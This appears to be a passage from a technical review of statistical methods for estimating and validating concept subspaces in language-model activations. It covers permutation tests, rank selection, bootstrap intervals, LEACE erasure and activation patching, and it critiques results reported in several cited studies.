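Real whitening won only about half the time, so the results show hardly any benefit from it. Acharya and colleagues suggest that any benefit comes from damping high-variance directions, whatever they represent. The experiment also provides no evidence about whitening with Σ_W, which serves a different purpose. One could test whitening with Σ_W by giving S_W random eigenvectors, keeping its eigenvalues, and recomputing the held-out score of Fisher's direction. If the score stayed the same, the real pattern of scatter within classes would not be contributing to it.

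### Why a significant result can still be due to a nuisance variable

Shuffling labels breaks their connection with everything, including the concept, the topic, the length of the text and the source of the data. A small p-value therefore shows that the activations contain something related to the labels, but not what it is. In Braun's simulations, a test based on probe accuracy alone rejected the shuffled-label null every time, although the two sets of questions differed only in surface features. These rejections were correct, because the labels were associated with the activations.

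Answer length is a similar nuisance variable in the medical study, because Claude tended to make the correct answers longer when it rewrote them. A classifier that used only word count had an AUC of 0.60 to 0.77 on the held-out questions, which overlaps with the probes' range of 0.71 to 0.77. Shuffling the labels removes their association with length as well as with correctness, so the drop to 0.488 doesn't show whether the probes detected correctness or length.

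Mishra and colleagues addressed this by training and testing the probes on the original exam answers, where word count had an AUC of only 0.52. The probes still averaged 0.653, which is much better evidence than the shuffled-label test that the probes detect something besides length. Their average was well below the 0.775 they reached on the textbook rewrites, so length may have contributed to the higher score, although the rewriting changed other things too.

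More data of the same kind would only make such a result more significant. Shuffling labels within strata controls only for the variables that define the strata, and it fails when the nuisance variable and the label always change together.

Braun found a nearly complete overlap of this kind in WikiMIA, a dataset for testing whether models have memorised Wikipedia text. Its two classes come from before and after the models' training cutoff, so they also differ in subject matter and vocabulary. A classifier without access to the model's activations told them apart with about 86% accuracy. The probes also gave significant results on WikiMIA, but Braun declined to interpret them as evidence of memorisation.

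## How many dimensions to keep and how stable they are

A small p-value from a permutation test shows that the classes differ along at least one direction. A concept with K classes can have up to K − 1 discriminant directions, and some may be noise. Keeping too few directions loses part of the concept, while keeping too many adds ones that would change with a new sample.

### The K − 1 ceiling

With two classes, S_B has rank one, so there is only one dimension to keep. With more classes, the maximum number of dimensions depends on how the analyst labels the examples as well as on the model. If a model placed the numbers 0 to 198 along a straight line, one dimension would contain all the information about their values, but labelling each number as its own class would give a maximum of 198.

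The maximum number of dimensions also depends on how many samples each class must have. The sum of two numbers below 100 can take 199 values, but Kumar and colleagues dropped values with fewer than 30 correctly answered problems. This left 121 to 141 values, depending on the model, which limited the number of dimensions to between 120 and 140. Requiring 50 problems per value would have lowered the limit to between 73 and 100.

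The number of dimensions to keep also depends on the purpose. To remove a concept, one should usually project out every available dimension, but a few may be enough to read or steer it.

### Comparing each eigenvalue with shuffled labels

A common rule compares the eigenvalues with those obtained after shuffling the class labels. The analyst sorts the eigenvalues from each shuffle in descending order and computes a high percentile across shuffles at each rank. The analyst then keeps the leading eigenvalues from the true labels, stopping at the first that doesn't exceed the percentile for its rank.

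Kumar and colleagues applied this rule to S_B without whitening, using the 99th percentile of 1,000 shuffles. They kept at least one direction in 1,445 of 1,620 combinations of model, task, layer and concept (89%). Of the rest, 155 had fewer than two values with enough problems, and 20 failed the permutation test. The subspaces had a median of 9 dimensions, a mean of 18.3 and a maximum of 199.

Nine is also the maximum for a digit, which suggests that the test often kept every possible dimension. With thousands of problems, even a slight difference between class means can exceed the 99th percentile. The rank is therefore the number of differences detectable with this sample size, some of which may be too small to matter.

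Shuffling all the labels is also valid only for the first eigenvalue, because it reproduces the case where no direction separates the classes. If exactly one direction really separates them, the second eigenvalue from the unshuffled data is the largest of K − 2 noise eigenvalues. The rule compares it with the second largest of K − 1 noise eigenvalues, which tends to be smaller.

The second eigenvalue would exceed the 95th percentile of its shuffled counterparts about 32% of the time, instead of the intended 5%, if there were three classes of normally distributed, whitened activations with one strong real dimension, many dimensions in total and far more examples than dimensions.

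Without whitening, shuffling also causes an error in the opposite direction, because it turns the real difference between classes into extra scatter, which raises the shuffled eigenvalues. So it is hard to say whether Kumar and colleagues' rule keeps too many directions or too few.

### Removing each dimension before testing the next

*Permutation Inference for Canonical Correlation Analysis* (Winkler, Renaud and colleagues, 2020) describes this problem in brain imaging and proposes a stepwise solution. The solution also applies to Fisher's method, because canonical correlation with class labels finds the same directions. It needs at least as many examples as activation dimensions and label columns combined, which usually means reducing the number of activation dimensions first.

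1. Run canonical correlation analysis on the activations and on K − 1 columns that code the labels. Save each example's scores on both sides. Also keep the activation dimensions that the scores leave out, so that the shuffled data have the same opportunity to overfit as the real data.
2. To test dimension k, discard the first k − 1 scores on both sides.
3. Shuffle the rows of one side, rerun the analysis on what remains, and record the largest correlation.
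4. Repeat this many times, and compute a p-value by comparing the real kth correlation with the recorded ones.
5. Go on to dimension k + 1 only if the result is significant. Otherwise stop and keep the first k − 1 dimensions.

If the test at each step is valid, this procedure has at most a 5% chance of keeping any spurious dimension, because the first spurious dimension must pass its test before any later one can be kept. Reporting the largest p-value so far at each step gives the same decisions and prevents a weak later dimension from appearing more significant than a stronger earlier one, which can happen with simple permutation p-values.

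Comparing every correlation with the largest one from each full shuffle, as one would when searching over layers, is too strict for later dimensions because their correlations are smaller by construction.

Winkler and colleagues consider two statistics. Roy's statistic uses only the kth squared correlation, r_k². Wilks's statistic combines all the correlations from the kth onward through the product of 1 − r_i², so it can detect several weak dimensions that would not stand out individually.

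They also warn against regressing out a nuisance variable, such as prompt length, and then shuffling the residuals. The regression makes the residuals depend on one another, so they are no longer exchangeable and the test gives too many false positives. They fix this by expressing the residuals in a smaller set of coordinates, where they are exchangeable, before shuffling.

### Noise edges from random matrix theory

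A formula can sometimes replace the shuffles. If n examples have p independent coordinates with the same variance σ², the eigenvalues of their sample covariance spread out over a predictable range. The Marčenko–Pastur law gives its upper edge as

σ²(1 + √γ)², with γ = p/n.

For σ² = 1 and γ = 0.5, the edge is 2.9. This is why the eigenvalues of S_W ranged up to about 2.9 in the earlier example with 100 dimensions and 200 examples.

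A similar calculation applies to class means. With variance 1 in every direction and no true differences, the K − 1 nonzero eigenvalues of S_B fall roughly between

(√d − √(K − 1))²/n and (√d + √(K − 1))²/n.

For ten digits with 30 examples each and d = 4,096, the noise range is 12.4 to 15.0, so all nine eigenvalues look large and similar even when they reflect only noise. A real dimension's eigenvalue also usually stays within this range if its true between-class variance is below about √(d(K − 1))/n, which is 0.64 here.

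Kumar and colleagues used the Marčenko–Pastur edge to examine what remained outside each subspace, not to choose its rank. They considered the edge usable only for γ below 0.7. The addition problems met this condition, but the multiplication problems did not, because they had fewer correct answers than dimensions. For addition, the largest eigenvalue outside the subspace averaged 6 to 8 times the edge, depending on the model, and reached 27 times in one case.

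They conclude that the activations contain structure outside the subspace. This is reasonable, but that structure may have nothing to do with the concept. The formula assumes equal variance in every direction, so any direction with unusually high variance can exceed the edge. An analyst who used the edge to choose the number of concept dimensions would probably keep far too many.

### Held-out score against rank

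The most direct way to test an extra dimension is to check whether it improves predictions. For each rank r, the analyst fits the subspace on the training folds, keeps its first r directions, and scores them on the held-out fold. The scores usually rise with r and then level off, so choosing the rank with the highest score can add dimensions that barely improve predictions. The one-standard-error rule instead selects the smallest rank whose score is within one standard error of the best. If the analyst also reports these scores as the final result, they should choose the rank in the inner loop of a nested cross-validation.

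Kumar and colleagues applied the one-standard-error rule to directions inside their subspaces, as a diagnostic that did not change the rank. But they had fitted each subspace to all the problems, including those in the test folds, so the scores may make later directions look more useful than they are.

Yuan and Su chose ten dimensions for their 18 reasoning concepts by looking for where adding dimensions stopped improving the fit much. They measured fit as the correlation between distances in the subspace and an ideal pattern, in which examples of the same concept are close together and all other pairs are equally far apart. For Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation rose from 0.265 with one dimension to 0.354 with five and 0.368 with ten, then only to 0.374 with all 17. Ten is therefore reasonable, but eight gave almost the same correlation, 0.366.

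The curve comes from the same examples that determined the subspace. Yuan and Su separately tested new concepts by fitting the subspace to some of the 18 and evaluating it on the rest. In Llama, the correlation was 0.41 with three concepts held out and 0.31 with nine, so the subspace is useful beyond the concepts that defined it. Probe accuracy was 43.8% with three held out and 33.2% with nine. The stated chance level of 5.6% is correct if the probe classified among all 18 concepts. If it classified only among those held out, chance would be 33% with three and 11% with nine, and the 43.8% would be much less impressive.

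### A rank for many layers at once

In *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used shuffling to choose the rank of a subspace shared by many layers. They showed six models between 1 and 48 worked examples, then gave them a description, such as "dried grape", and asked for the matching word. The descriptions came from a set of 1,854 everyday objects. They then looked for patterns across these objects that appeared in all of a model's middle and late layers.

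They used generalised canonical correlation analysis, which extends canonical correlation to more than two sets of variables. If X_ℓ contains the centred activations at layer ℓ, with one row per object, the method takes the leading eigenvectors of

S = Σ_ℓ X_ℓ(X_ℓᵀX_ℓ + λI)⁻¹X_ℓᵀ.

To estimate how large the eigenvalues would be by chance, they shuffled the objects separately within each layer 500 times, which breaks the match between layers but keeps the covariance within each one. They then counted every eigenvalue from the unshuffled data that was above the 95th percentile of the shuffled eigenvalues at the same position. They did not remove earlier dimensions or stop at the first eigenvalue that failed the test. For Llama 3.1 70B, the median rank over five runs was 1,180 out of 8,192, with a range of only 1,176 to 1,181.

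The narrow range doesn't show that the rank is correct. All six models have more dimensions than there are objects, so without the ridge term λI, and with activations in general position, each layer could reproduce any pattern across the objects exactly. The nonzero eigenvalues would then all be equal, and shuffling wouldn't change them. As the paper defines the method, real and shuffled eigenvalues therefore differ only because of the ridge, which the researchers set to λ = 0.01. Repeating the test with other values of λ would show how much the rank depends on it.

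Xu and colleagues compared their rank with fixed ranks of 64, 128, 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048. Up to 1,024, the arrangement of objects in the subspace stayed almost the same from layer to layer. At 2,048 it became much less consistent. They attribute this to weaker directions that depend more on context. But 1,854 objects can span at most 1,853 dimensions after centring, so at least 195 of the 2,048 could not have come from the data.

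They also tested how much each subspace contributes to the model's predictions. They corrupted part of the prompt, then restored the part of the original activation inside the subspace. Performance recovered more as the rank increased, including from 1,180 to 2,048 dimensions. In another test, they kept only the part of the activation inside the subspace. At most layers, 1,180 dimensions preserved almost all the performance, about as much as 2,048 did. At every rank, the fitted subspace did much better than random subspaces of the same size. These results support a rank somewhere above 1,000, but not 1,180 specifically.

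### Bootstrap intervals

A rank or score is more informative when reported with an interval. The bootstrap treats the sample as the population and draws new samples from it.

1. From u sampling units, such as questions, draw u with replacement. Include all of a question's activations each time it is drawn.
2. Refit the subspace and repeat every choice that depends on the data.
3. Recompute the statistic.
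4. Repeat at least 1,000 times, and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as a 95% interval.

The resampled units must match the claim. The same concept at five layers does not provide five independent results. Kumar and colleagues, for example, calculated intervals for some of their summary figures by resampling whole concepts, keeping all of a concept's layers and settings together.

The number of units being resampled also matters more than the number of resamples. Xu and colleagues report intervals from 10,000 bootstrap resamples across five runs. If they resampled the five run averages, only 126 distinct resamples were possible, and for roughly normal averages a nominal 95% interval would contain the true mean about 85% of the time.

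### Where the bootstrap fails

When u units are resampled with replacement, the chance of missing a particular unit is (1 − 1/u)^u, which is about 37% unless u is very small. A resample of 200 examples therefore contains only about 126 different ones. This has little effect on a simple average but a large effect on Fisher's method in high dimensions.

In the earlier example of 100 dimensions and 100 examples in each of two classes with no true difference, the squared canonical correlation ρ² averages 100/199 = 0.50 in the original sample, which corresponds to a Fisher ratio of 1. A typical resample has about 126 different examples, so the same formula gives 100/125 = 0.80. The unequal numbers of copies raise this to about 0.82, which corresponds to a Fisher ratio of about 4.6. The ratio rises because the copies leave S_W with far too little variance in some directions. With 150 dimensions,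 the ratio is about 3 in the original sample but infinite in a typical resample, where the dimensions outnumber the different examples and data piling occurs.

Bootstrap intervals can fail even when no matrix is inverted. In the earlier example with 4,096 independent coordinates and 20 examples per class, the squared distance between the sample means was about 410 by chance alone. Resampling adds nearly as much again, so a 95% interval would run from roughly 640 to 990, which excludes both the true value of 0 and the sample estimate of 410.

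Copies also cause problems in cross-validation because they can land in both the training and test folds. If resampled examples are split at random into five folds, about 55% of the test examples have an identical copy in the training folds. Putting all copies of a unit in the same fold prevents this. Another option is to fit the subspace to the resample and test it on the 37% of units not drawn, though the scores tend to be somewhat low because the fit uses fewer distinct units.

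When a dimension has no true separation, its Fisher ratio is zero, but every resampled estimate is positive because an estimated ratio cannot be negative. The interval therefore excludes the correct value, and the stepwise permutation test is a better way to decide whether the dimension exists. When two eigenvalues are nearly equal, their directions may swap places or mix from one resample to the next. An interval for the "second direction" is then hard to interpret, although the plane containing both directions may be quite stable.

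To avoid copies altogether, one can draw half the units without replacement, or split the units into two separate halves and compare the subspaces.

### Resampling scores without refitting

A simpler bootstrap keeps the fitted subspace fixed and resamples only the test scores, so its interval leaves out how much the subspace would change with different training data. Either interval can be useful, provided the analyst states which one they are reporting.

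Yuan and Su used the simpler version. They ran a model on an example in one form, such as Python code, and replaced the ten subspace dimensions of its activation with those from another form, such as English. They measured the share of the ten most probable next tokens that stayed the same. For the intervals, they resampled the 18 concepts 5,000 times, keeping all the scores for a concept together. The code they provide does not refit the subspace.

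| Model | Share of tokens preserved | Reported 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.904 | 0.82–0.89 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.922 | 0.87–0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.943 | 0.87–0.90 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.955 | 0.91–0.94 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.941 | 0.89–0.92 |

All five estimates lie above their intervals. Resampling concepts should give averages on either side of the original one, so the estimates and the intervals probably describe different quantities. The estimate for Mistral also appears in a breakdown that covers only its best layer and the change from English to mathematical notation, so the intervals may come from an average over more layers or forms.

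Resampling by concept was still a sensible choice, because instances of the same concept are likely to have similar scores. But a refitted interval would be hard to calculate, because a typical resample would contain only about 12 of the 18 concepts, so the class means would span at most 11 dimensions instead of 17.

### Principal angles and overlap

Comparing subspaces from two samples requires a measure that doesn't depend on the choice of basis. Let U and V be d × k matrices whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the two subspaces. The singular values of UᵀV are the cosines of the principal angles θ₁, …, θ_k. The first angle is the smallest between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other. The second is the smallest between directions perpendicular to that first pair, and so on.

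The overlap is the average squared cosine:

‖UᵀV‖²_F / k = (cos²θ₁ + … + cos²θ_k)/k,

where ‖·‖²_F is the sum of the squared entries. It is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones. For example, if two planes share one direction and their other directions are 60 degrees apart, the overlap is (1 + 0.25)/2 = 0.625.

A random unit vector has, on average, a share k/d of its squared length inside any given k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space, so two random k-dimensional subspaces have an average overlap of k/d. For nine dimensions out of 4,096, this is only 0.0022. But Xu and colleagues' subspace for Qwen2.5 3B has 1,537 of the model's 2,048 dimensions, and random subspaces of that size have an average overlap of 0.75. Xu and colleagues found that random subspaces often affected this model's predictions as much as the fitted one did, and suggest that smaller models represent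 the relevant information more diffusely. The size of the random subspaces could also explain much of this result.

For single directions, the overlap is the squared cosine. Between the two halves of the prompts, Jalal-Kamali found a cosine of 0.82 for the mean differences, which is an overlap of 0.67, and a cosine of 0.29 for the ridge-regularised directions, which is an overlap of 0.08.

### Chance overlap when activations vary unequally

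The k/d baseline is too low for unwhitened subspaces. It assumes that they are equally likely to point anywhere, but chance differences between class means tend to lie in directions where activations vary a lot. If the classes have no true differences, the unwhitened subspaces from two independent samples overlap by roughly k/D on average, where D is the effective number of dimensions defined earlier and k is much smaller than D. With k = 9 and D = 100, this is 0.09, about 40 times the k/d baseline, so an overlap of 0.09 would not be evidence of a stable concept.

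A better baseline is the overlap between subspaces fitted to shuffled labels, computed over many shuffles. This preserves the unequal variances, the sample sizes and the fitting method. The overlap depends on the coordinates, as angles do, so both subspaces should be fitted to activations with the same scaling or whitening.

Kumar and colleagues compared subspaces for different concepts by their smallest principal angle. They counted two concepts as overlapping if this angle was more than 10 degrees below the 5th percentile for 1,000 pairs of random subspaces of the same ranks. They also corrected for the number of pairs tested. On average, 80% of concept pairs in addition and 90% in multiplication overlapped by this criterion.

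The criterion is fairly easy to meet. For two nine-dimensional subspaces, the 5th percentile is about 84 degrees, so an angle below about 74 degrees would meet it. The subspaces could therefore pass even if their closest pair of directions had a cosine of only 0.27 and the other eight pairs were perpendicular. Even if they shared one direction exactly and were otherwise perpendicular, their overlap would be only 1/9.

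Unequal variance probably contributed to the high percentages too. Kumar and colleagues checked whether projecting the activations onto each subspace changed the order of the distances between problems. In at least half the cases the order barely changed, with a rank correlation of at least 0.99985. This suggests that a few directions account for most of the differences between problems and that many of the subspaces include those directions. Such subspaces would overlap regardless of which concepts they represented. Kumar and colleagues point out that overlap is also expected because many of the concepts are calculated from the same digits.

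Yuan and Su's comparison between models also needs a stricter baseline. They projected all 324 examples onto each model's ten-dimensional subspace and found average canonical correlations of 0.79 to 0.92 between models. But each subspace keeps ten of the 17 dimensions in which the same 18 concept means can differ. If two models arranged the concepts independently, the squared canonical correlations between their concept means would still average about 10/17, or 0.59. The reported figures come from individual examples, so this isn't their exact baseline. Recomputing the correlations after randomly matching each concept in one model with a different concept in the other would show how much of the agreement is due to chance.

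### Replacing one vector with a distribution

Because a linear probe's vector varies with both the data and the training, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single Concept Vector*, describe a concept by a Gaussian distribution of vectors rather than a single vector. They call this a Gaussian Concept Subspace. They tested it on several language models and used it to steer the emotion of generated text. They report that its vectors can potentially balance steering strength against fluency.

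The vectors in such a distribution can vary because the concept has several dimensions or because of estimation error. Estimation error should shrink as the number of independent examples grows, while variation due to several dimensions may remain however much data one collects. Fitting the distribution again with twice as many examples would help to distinguish the two. The difference between the means of two classes has only one dimension, so a wide spread among estimates of it would be a sign of too little data.

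## Whether the subspace holds the concept and whether the model uses it

Researchers who say that a subspace carries a concept may mean that a probe can decode the concept inside the subspace, that no probe can decode it outside the subspace, or that changing the subspace changes what the model does. These claims need separate tests because an activation may contain several copies of a concept, and the model may not use information that a probe can decode.

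### Retention, leakage, purity and interference

Naowarat and colleagues propose four measures based on linear probes. Suppose we have estimated a subspace for gender and have labels for profession. Retention is the accuracy of a gender probe trained on activations projected into the subspace, and leakage is the accuracy of a gender probe trained on what remains after removing the subspace. Purity is the error rate of a profession probe inside the subspace, and interference is the error rate of a profession probe outside it. A good gender subspace has high retention and purity, and low leakage and interference.

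They tested these measures on short biographies labelled with two genders and 28 professions, using the language model BERT to turn each biography into one activation. A probe given the full activation identified gender 99.1% of the time. Always guessing the more common gender would be right 53.5% of the time. For the gender subspace, retention should therefore be close to 99.1% and leakage close to 53.5%. The same two accuracies for profession were 74.7% and 30.0%, so the gender subspace should have purity near 70.0% and interference near 25.3%. A profession subspace should have purity near 46.5% and interference near 0.9%.

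They estimated each subspace, trained the probes and tested them on three separate sets of biographies. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Concept | Estimator | Retention | Leakage | Purity | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Logistic regression | 99.3 | 98.7 | 70.0 | 25.5 |
| Gender | Fisher's discriminant | 99.3 | 99.0 | 70.0 | 25.3 |
| Gender | LEACE | 99.3 | 58.6 | 70.0 | 26.5 |
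| Gender | Activation–label covariance | 99.1 | 58.6 | 70.0 | 26.5 |
| Gender | Random | 60.3 | 99.1 | 70.0 | 25.3 |
| Profession | Logistic regression | 77.7 | 63.8 | 13.5 | 0.8 |
| Profession | Fisher's discriminant | 76.0 | 63.0 | 26.6 | 0.8 |
| Profession | LEACE | 76.0 | 30.0 | 26.6 | 15.1 |
| Profession | Activation–label covariance | 72.0 | 30.0 | 0.8 | 15.2 |
| Profession | Random | 53.4 | 74.3 | 4.6 | 0.9 |

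A new probe identifies gender almost as well without the Fisher direction (99.0%) as with it (99.3%), even though Fisher's discriminant looks ideal when we measure only retention. Several different subspaces can therefore have high retention for the same concept, and Naowarat and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about a concept's geometry from just one of them.

The profession subspaces also contain gender. A probe using only the profession subspace from the activation–label covariance misidentifies gender just 0.8% of the time, probably because some professions in the dataset have far more women than others, so the average activations for professions also differ along gender. Removing this subspace raises the error for gender from 0.9% to 15.2%. Removing the gender subspace barely affects profession, partly because the gender subspace has only one dimension and BERT appears to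 represent profession redundantly. Disentanglement therefore has to be measured in both directions.

A random subspace is a useful baseline for retention. Naowarat and colleagues found that in a version of BERT fine-tuned to predict profession, even a random subspace identified profession 84.1% of the time, the same as the full activation. High retention in that model would therefore not show that the directions were well chosen.

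### Why the concept survives the removal of a Fisher direction

Removing the Fisher direction w = Σ_W⁻¹δ with an ordinary perpendicular projection leaves part of the mean difference δ in place. The squared separation that remains for a new linear probe is

Δ² − ‖w‖⁴ / (wᵀΣ_W⁻¹w).

In the earlier worked example, with Σ_W = diag(4, 0.25) and δ = (2, 0.5), this is 2 − 1.12 = 0.88. The best accuracy falls from 76% to 68%, which is still above the 50% expected by chance.

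The loss can be much smaller in more dimensions. Suppose an activation has ten groups of coordinates, each with a tenth of the within-class variance of the group before it, and all ten contribute equally to Δ². The Fisher direction gives most of its weight to the group with the least variance. Removing this direction reduces Δ² by only 12%, because a new probe can use the other groups.

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) repeatedly trains a probe and removes its direction from the activations, until new probes fail. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* tests INLP and LEACE on activations for seven traits, such as sycophancy and humour, in two Qwen models and a Llama model. The study fits each removal method on 120 examples, then trains a new probe on 40 others and tests that probe on another 40. Averaged over models and traits, the probe's balanced accuracy is 89.3% before any removal.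 INLP lowers it to 82.9% by removing one direction and to 66.9% by removing 20. LEACE lowers it to 66.3% by removing one. The mean squared change to the activations is 8% of their variance with LEACE and 55% with 20 rounds of INLP.

### LEACE's oblique projection

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) makes the class means equal with the smallest possible change to the activations. Let x be an activation after subtracting the overall mean, y its one-hot label, and C = Cov(x, y) the activation–label covariance. C is zero exactly when the class means are equal.

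We look for a matrix P such that x − Px has zero covariance with y, which requires PC = C. Many matrices satisfy this condition, and we want the one with the smallest average squared change, E‖Px‖².

1. Let ŷ = CᵀΣ⁻¹x be the best linear prediction of the labels from the activation, where Σ is the total covariance. The prediction error y − ŷ is uncorrelated with every linear function of x.
2. Choose any weighted sum of coordinates, cᵀx. To remove its covariance with the labels, we must subtract a linear function of x that has the same covariance with ŷ as cᵀx does.
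3. The regression of cᵀx on ŷ is such a function. Any other is this regression plus something uncorrelated with ŷ, which only adds variance, so the regression is the smallest change.
4. This holds for every c, so the best edit subtracts from x its regression on ŷ:

x′ = x − C(CᵀΣ⁻¹C)⁺CᵀΣ⁻¹x.

The ⁺ denotes the pseudo-inverse, which we need because the columns of C sum to zero. *LEACE* writes the same matrix as P = W⁻¹QW, where W = Σ^(−1/2) whitens the activations and Q is the perpendicular projection onto the columns of WC. The method therefore whitens the activations, removes the concept subspace and reverses the whitening. P is a projection because P² = P, but it is usually oblique in the original coordinates.

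With two classes, the formula becomes

x′ = x − [wᵀx / wᵀδ] δ.

LEACE measures how far an activation extends along the reading direction w, then subtracts a corresponding amount of δ. In the worked example, with classes of equal size, the mean squared change is 3.19. Removing δ with a perpendicular projection also makes the class means equal, but the mean squared change is 4.84.

The formula explains why, in the BERT results, LEACE has the same retention and purity as Fisher's discriminant and almost the same leakage and interference as the activation–label covariance. Inside the subspace, Px depends on x only through ŷ, which contains the same information as the Fisher scores. Outside it, LEACE and the covariance estimator both remove the directions in which the class means differ, so a linear probe gets the same information from what remains. LEACE does best overall because it uses one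 set of directions to read the concept and another to remove it.

### Zero leakage on the fitted examples only

If we compute C from a sample, PC = C holds exactly for that sample, which is why LEACE has zero leakage on the examples used to fit it. New examples have slightly different class means, so some of the concept remains.

We can estimate how much remains for two normal classes with a shared covariance. Let E = d(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) be the expected squared sampling error in the whitened mean difference. Removing the estimated difference leaves a squared separation of roughly

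Δ²E / (Δ² + E).

When d = 768 and Δ = 4, the best possible accuracy before removal is 98%. After removal, a probe with unlimited training data could still reach about 92% if we estimated the means from 100 examples per class, 72% with 1,000 and 58% with 10,000. A probe with limited training data may do worse, so low measured leakage can also mean that the probe had too few examples to find what was left.

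Even removing all linear gender information from activations would not show how a model or classifier uses gender. *LEACE* tests a classifier that predicts professions from BERT activations edited in this way. Its accuracy was 77.3%, compared with 79.3% for the original activations. Its gender bias, measured as the typical difference between men and women in how often it recognised their profession, fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Because this was a new classifier trained on BERT's activations, the result doesn't show how BERT itself uses gender. To study a model's own use of a concept, the paper also applies LEACE to every layer in turn, a procedure called concept scrubbing, and measures the effect on the model's predictions.

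### Speech sounds and speakers

Naowarat and colleagues also applied the four measures to phones (speech sounds) and speakers in the 768-dimensional eleventh layer of HuBERT. All three sets of recordings had the same 39 phone classes, but the speakers used to find the subspaces were different from those used to train the probes.

| Concept | Estimator | Retention | Leakage | Purity | Interference |
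|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phones | Logistic regression | 87.0 | 85.6 | 93.1 | 22.6 |
| Phones | Fisher's discriminant | 82.5 | 86.0 | 94.6 | 22.0 |
| Phones | LEACE | 82.6 | 29.6 | 94.3 | 21.2 |
| Phones | Activation–label covariance | 76.6 | 29.6 | 94.8 | 21.1 |
| Phones | Random | 57.9 | 87.6 | 92.5 | 22.5 |
| Speakers | Logistic regression | 47.3 | 63.0 | 73.8 | 12.4 |
| Speakers | Fisher's discriminant | 48.8 | 63.6 | 88.3 | 12.4 |
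| Speakers | LEACE | 48.9 | 54.4 | 88.3 | 12.5 |
| Speakers | Activation–label covariance | 18.0 | 54.4 | 39.4 | 12.5 |
| Speakers | Random | 7.5 | 77.4 | 42.3 | 12.4 |

Phones can be identified from the full activation with 87.8% accuracy, and always guessing the most common phone is right 7.8% of the time. The LEACE subspace therefore contains most of the phone information, but its leakage of 29.6% is well above chance. Phones and speakers interfere little with each other. Removing the speaker subspace raises the phone error only from 12.2% to 12.5%.

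No estimator found a subspace that contained the speaker information well. LEACE retained far less than the 79.9% available in the full activation, and it leaked 54.4%, where chance is 2.7%. When Naowarat and colleagues estimated the subspace from the same recordings used to train the probes, leakage fell to chance. LEACE can therefore remove the differences between speakers it was fitted on, but the directions that distinguish one group of 40 speakers are not the ones that best distinguish another. They also found no well-contained speaker subspace in HuBERT's other layers, since earlier layers had higher speaker retention but also higher leakage.

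Estimating the subspace from 1,172 speakers helped only modestly when it was kept at 40 dimensions. The next table shows the results with more dimensions.

| Dimensions | Retention | Leakage | Purity | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60.9 | 39.7 | 89.0 | 12.4 |
| 100 | 70.2 | 23.8 | 83.9 | 12.6 |
| 200 | 73.8 | 15.4 | 73.5 | 13.2 |
| 400 | 76.7 | 8.7 | 44.9 | 15.2 |
| 700 | 79.0 | 3.7 | 13.9 | 36.6 |

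At 400 dimensions, the subspace captures nearly all the speaker information but also holds enough phone information to identify more than half the phones, since a purity of 44.9% means an accuracy of 55.1%. A subspace with 700 of the 768 dimensions passes the containment test but is not a compact representation of speakers. Other concepts with an open-ended set of classes, such as languages or people's faces, are likely to have the same problem.

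### Swapping a subspace between two runs

Probes show what information is available, but only an intervention can show whether the model uses it. Activation patching copies part of an activation from a donor run into a recipient run. For a subspace with projection P, the patched activation is

h′ = h_recipient + P(h_donor − h_recipient).

The choice of subspace also affects how much of the difference between the class means is transferred. A perpendicular projection onto δ transfers all of it. In the worked example, projecting onto w would transfer a vector with only 22% of the difference's squared length and leave the rest of the recipient's activation unchanged.

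Zhang and Li (2026), in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, used patching on small recurrent networks that track a sequence of shuffles. Each input rearranges five objects by one of 60 permutations, and the network must output the resulting arrangement after every step. Partway through training, six networks behaved as if they tracked the positions of two particular objects but not the other three. Those two objects can occupy 5 × 4 = 20 pairs of positions, and each pair fits three of the 60 arrangements, so accuracy stayed near one-third.

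Zhang and Li averaged the recurrent state for each of the 20 pairs and found the leading directions in which these means differed. Differences among 20 means can span up to 19 dimensions, but three were enough in four of the networks and seven in the other two. Zhang and Li then swapped the state's components along these directions between runs and let each recipient run continue with its own inputs. If the subspace stores the two positions, later predictions should start from the donor's positions and update them using the recipient's inputs.

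This happened on 90.0% to 99.9% of predictions over the next 50 steps, depending on the network and stage of training. Replacing the layer's entire state gave figures within 2.5 percentage points of these. When Zhang and Li swapped everything except these directions, the predictions followed the recipient's original positions 89.1% to 99.9% of the time. In the two networks where the subspace had seven dimensions, it consisted of a three-dimensional part and a four-dimensional part. Swapping either part alone did not transfer the positions reliably, but swapping both did.

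This is strong evidence of use because the effect lasts through many further computations. But it comes from an artificial task in which researchers know the exact state at every step, and they can't be that certain with a language model.

Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, tried a similar experiment on Llama 3 8B. They gave the model 12 examples of a relation, such as countries and their capitals, and asked it to complete another. They used 34 relations with 90 questions each. They also made corrupted prompts that disrupted the relation, for instance by shuffling the answers, but kept the format and length. They estimated the subspace from the covariance between activations and a matrix of target outputs, keeping enough directions to explain 98% of the squared covariance. The resulting subspace had 68 to 73 dimensions out of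 4,096.

| Activation at layer 30 | Accuracy | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted prompt, no patch | 40.0% | 0% |
| Patch of the concept subspace | 60.5% | 78.8% |
| Patch of everything outside it | 40.0% | 0% |
| Patch of the full activation | 65.5% | 98.1% |
| Clean prompt | 66.0% | 100% |

They also patched activations from prompts for one relation into prompts for another. When they patched the concept subspace, the model gave the answer for the first relation 58.8% of the time, compared with 2.5% without a patch, 2.3% with a random subspace of the same size, and 3.3% with a subspace estimated from unrelated relations. The subspace from unrelated relations is the stricter control because its directions also come from task data. Together with the patch outside the subspace, these controls make it unlikely that just any change of similar size would have the same effect.

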